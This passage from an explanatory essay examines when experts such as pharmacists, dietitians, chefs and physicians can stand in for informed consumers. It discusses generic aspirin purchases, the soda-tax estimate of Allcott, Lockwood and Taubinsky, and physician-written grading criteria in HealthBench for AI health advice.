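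The other explanation is that some people prefer the brand for reasons that learning about effectiveness wouldn't change. Evdokimova found that people were better at understanding that brands and generics are equivalent than that two products from the same brand are. In her model, shoppers often expected the generic to work at least as well as the brand and still preferred the brand. If she is right, part of the gap between pharmacists and other shoppers reflects habit or loyalty, and attributing the whole gap to missing information overstates how many people would switch if informed.

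An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could have a random half of a group of Bayer buyers talk briefly with a pharmacist, check a week later whether they understood and believed what the pharmacist said, and then track their purchases. If those who believed the pharmacist kept buying Bayer, pharmacists' own purchases would be a bad guide to what these buyers wanted.

### From aspirin to sugary drinks

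Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) applied the idea of a stand-in to a harder case, sugary drinks, in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*. They surveyed Homescan households about their knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They used the relationship between these answers and purchases to estimate that the average household would buy 31% to 37% fewer sugary drinks if everyone knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and nutritionists and had no self-control problems.

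This prediction assumes that knowledgeable people like sugary drinks as much as other people with similar recorded characteristics, which is a much stronger assumption than the equivalent one for aspirin. Someone who dislikes sweet drinks and worries about their weight has more reason to read about nutrition and perhaps to make a career of it. Allcott and colleagues asked people how much they liked the taste of such drinks and how important staying healthy was to them, and adjusted for their answers. This helps, but a brief survey answer measures a craving only roughly. Adjusting for concern about health may also hide part of the effect of knowledge, as with authoritarianism in the referendum estimates.

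The estimate of 31% to 37% also includes the effect of poor self-control, so only part of it reflects what people would buy if they knew more. A man who knows exactly what sugar does to his teeth and wishes he drank less cola may still open another can, and more information wouldn't help him.

### When a stand-in's choice is a good guide

Pharmacists are good stand-ins for aspirin buyers because the products are nearly identical and almost everyone buys them for the same purpose. Once a shopper knows that the products relieve a headache equally well, there is little left to disagree about except the price. The shopping chatbot's customers had a similarly simple goal only because the researchers wrote it for them.

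Both advantages disappear when choices depend on personal taste. Two colas differ in flavour, and a chef's preference for one does not reflect a fact that other drinkers are missing. Training may also have changed what the chef enjoys. After twenty years of tasting, a chef may find a popular sauce too sweet, and their choice then shows what a person with a trained palate wants. An ordinary diner would not acquire that palate by learning everything the chef knows.

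Agreement among experts offers a partial check on using their purchases as a guide. Bronnenberg and colleagues found suggestive evidence that information affected purchases of health products more where experts agreed more about whether store and national brands were equivalent. If experts who know the same facts choose differently, their choices must depend on something else, and no single expert can stand in for everyone. But agreement isn't enough, because members of a profession may share tastes as well as knowledge.

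Tests of AI systems also use experts to set the standard for advice to laypeople. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for grading a model's answers in 5,000 health conversations, many of them with ordinary users. The physicians are excellent stand-ins for a user with crushing chest pain, because they know what the pain may mean and nearly everyone who knew that would want an ambulance.

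Criteria written by physicians are less suitable when a user asks whether to take a tablet that slightly lowers the risk of a heart attack but often causes muscle aches. Physicians can establish how large both effects are, but not how much the aches would matter to a keen hill walker. In several of the studies described earlier, physicians were also worse than relatives at predicting patients' wishes. If the criteria reward recommending the tablet, a model loses marks for correctly predicting that this walker would refuse it. Criteria that reward asking what matters to the user partly avoid this problem, and some of HealthBench's criteria reward seeking missing context.

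An evaluator could instead have physicians check whether the model got the medical facts right and let users decide what to do with those facts. The evaluator would then score the model's sealed prediction against each user's choice. This is slower than grading with criteria written in advance, but the walker's own choice would count as the right answer for the walker.
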